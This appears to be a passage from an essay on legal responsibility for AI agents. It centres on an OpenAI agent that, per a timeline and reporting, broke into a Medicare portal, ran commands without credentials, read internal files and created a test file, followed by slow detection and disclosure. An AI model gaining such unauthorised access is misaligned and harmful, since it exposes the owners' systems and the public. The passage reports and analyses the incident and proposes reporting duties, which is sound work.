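| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness | 88 |

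In the email, OpenAI said that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, giving a similar assurance about personal information.

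Responsibility is simpler here than in room 412 because OpenAI built the agent and gave it the task. No outside user shared the decision, and no owner had granted the agent access to the non-public files. A lawsuit might still recover little, since the known damage was mostly the cost of investigating and securing the system. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law.

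The three periods of delay deserve different judgements. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and found it in a retrospective review of "billions" of runs, which suggests that its monitoring at the time was inadequate. It then waited at least 29 days to tell the owner. This delay is the hardest to excuse, because anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it in the meantime. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

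Services Australia caused part of the remaining delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard of the breach nine days after the email. An owner that publishes an address for urgent reports should have somebody watching it, but a company reporting its own agent's break-in should also phone.

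General data breach laws don't cover this situation well. Australia's scheme requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information that they hold. The government held the data here, and apparently none of it was personal, so the scheme gave OpenAI no clear duty to warn anyone. A rule for agents would need to put that duty on the company that runs the agent, with the deadline counted from when it discovers the unauthorised access.

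The delay can also be a separate act of negligence. If the provider of the assistant in room 412 detected the mistake at 21:19 and rang the front desk, staff could shut the window after about 10 litres of rain had come in, rather than the 240 litres that had come in by 23:14. The provider would still have to answer for the first 10 litres. If it waited until 23:14, a court could also blame it for the rest, even if the original command was an innocent mistake. If it rang at 21:19 but nobody at the hotel went upstairs, much of the later damage would be the hotel's fault.
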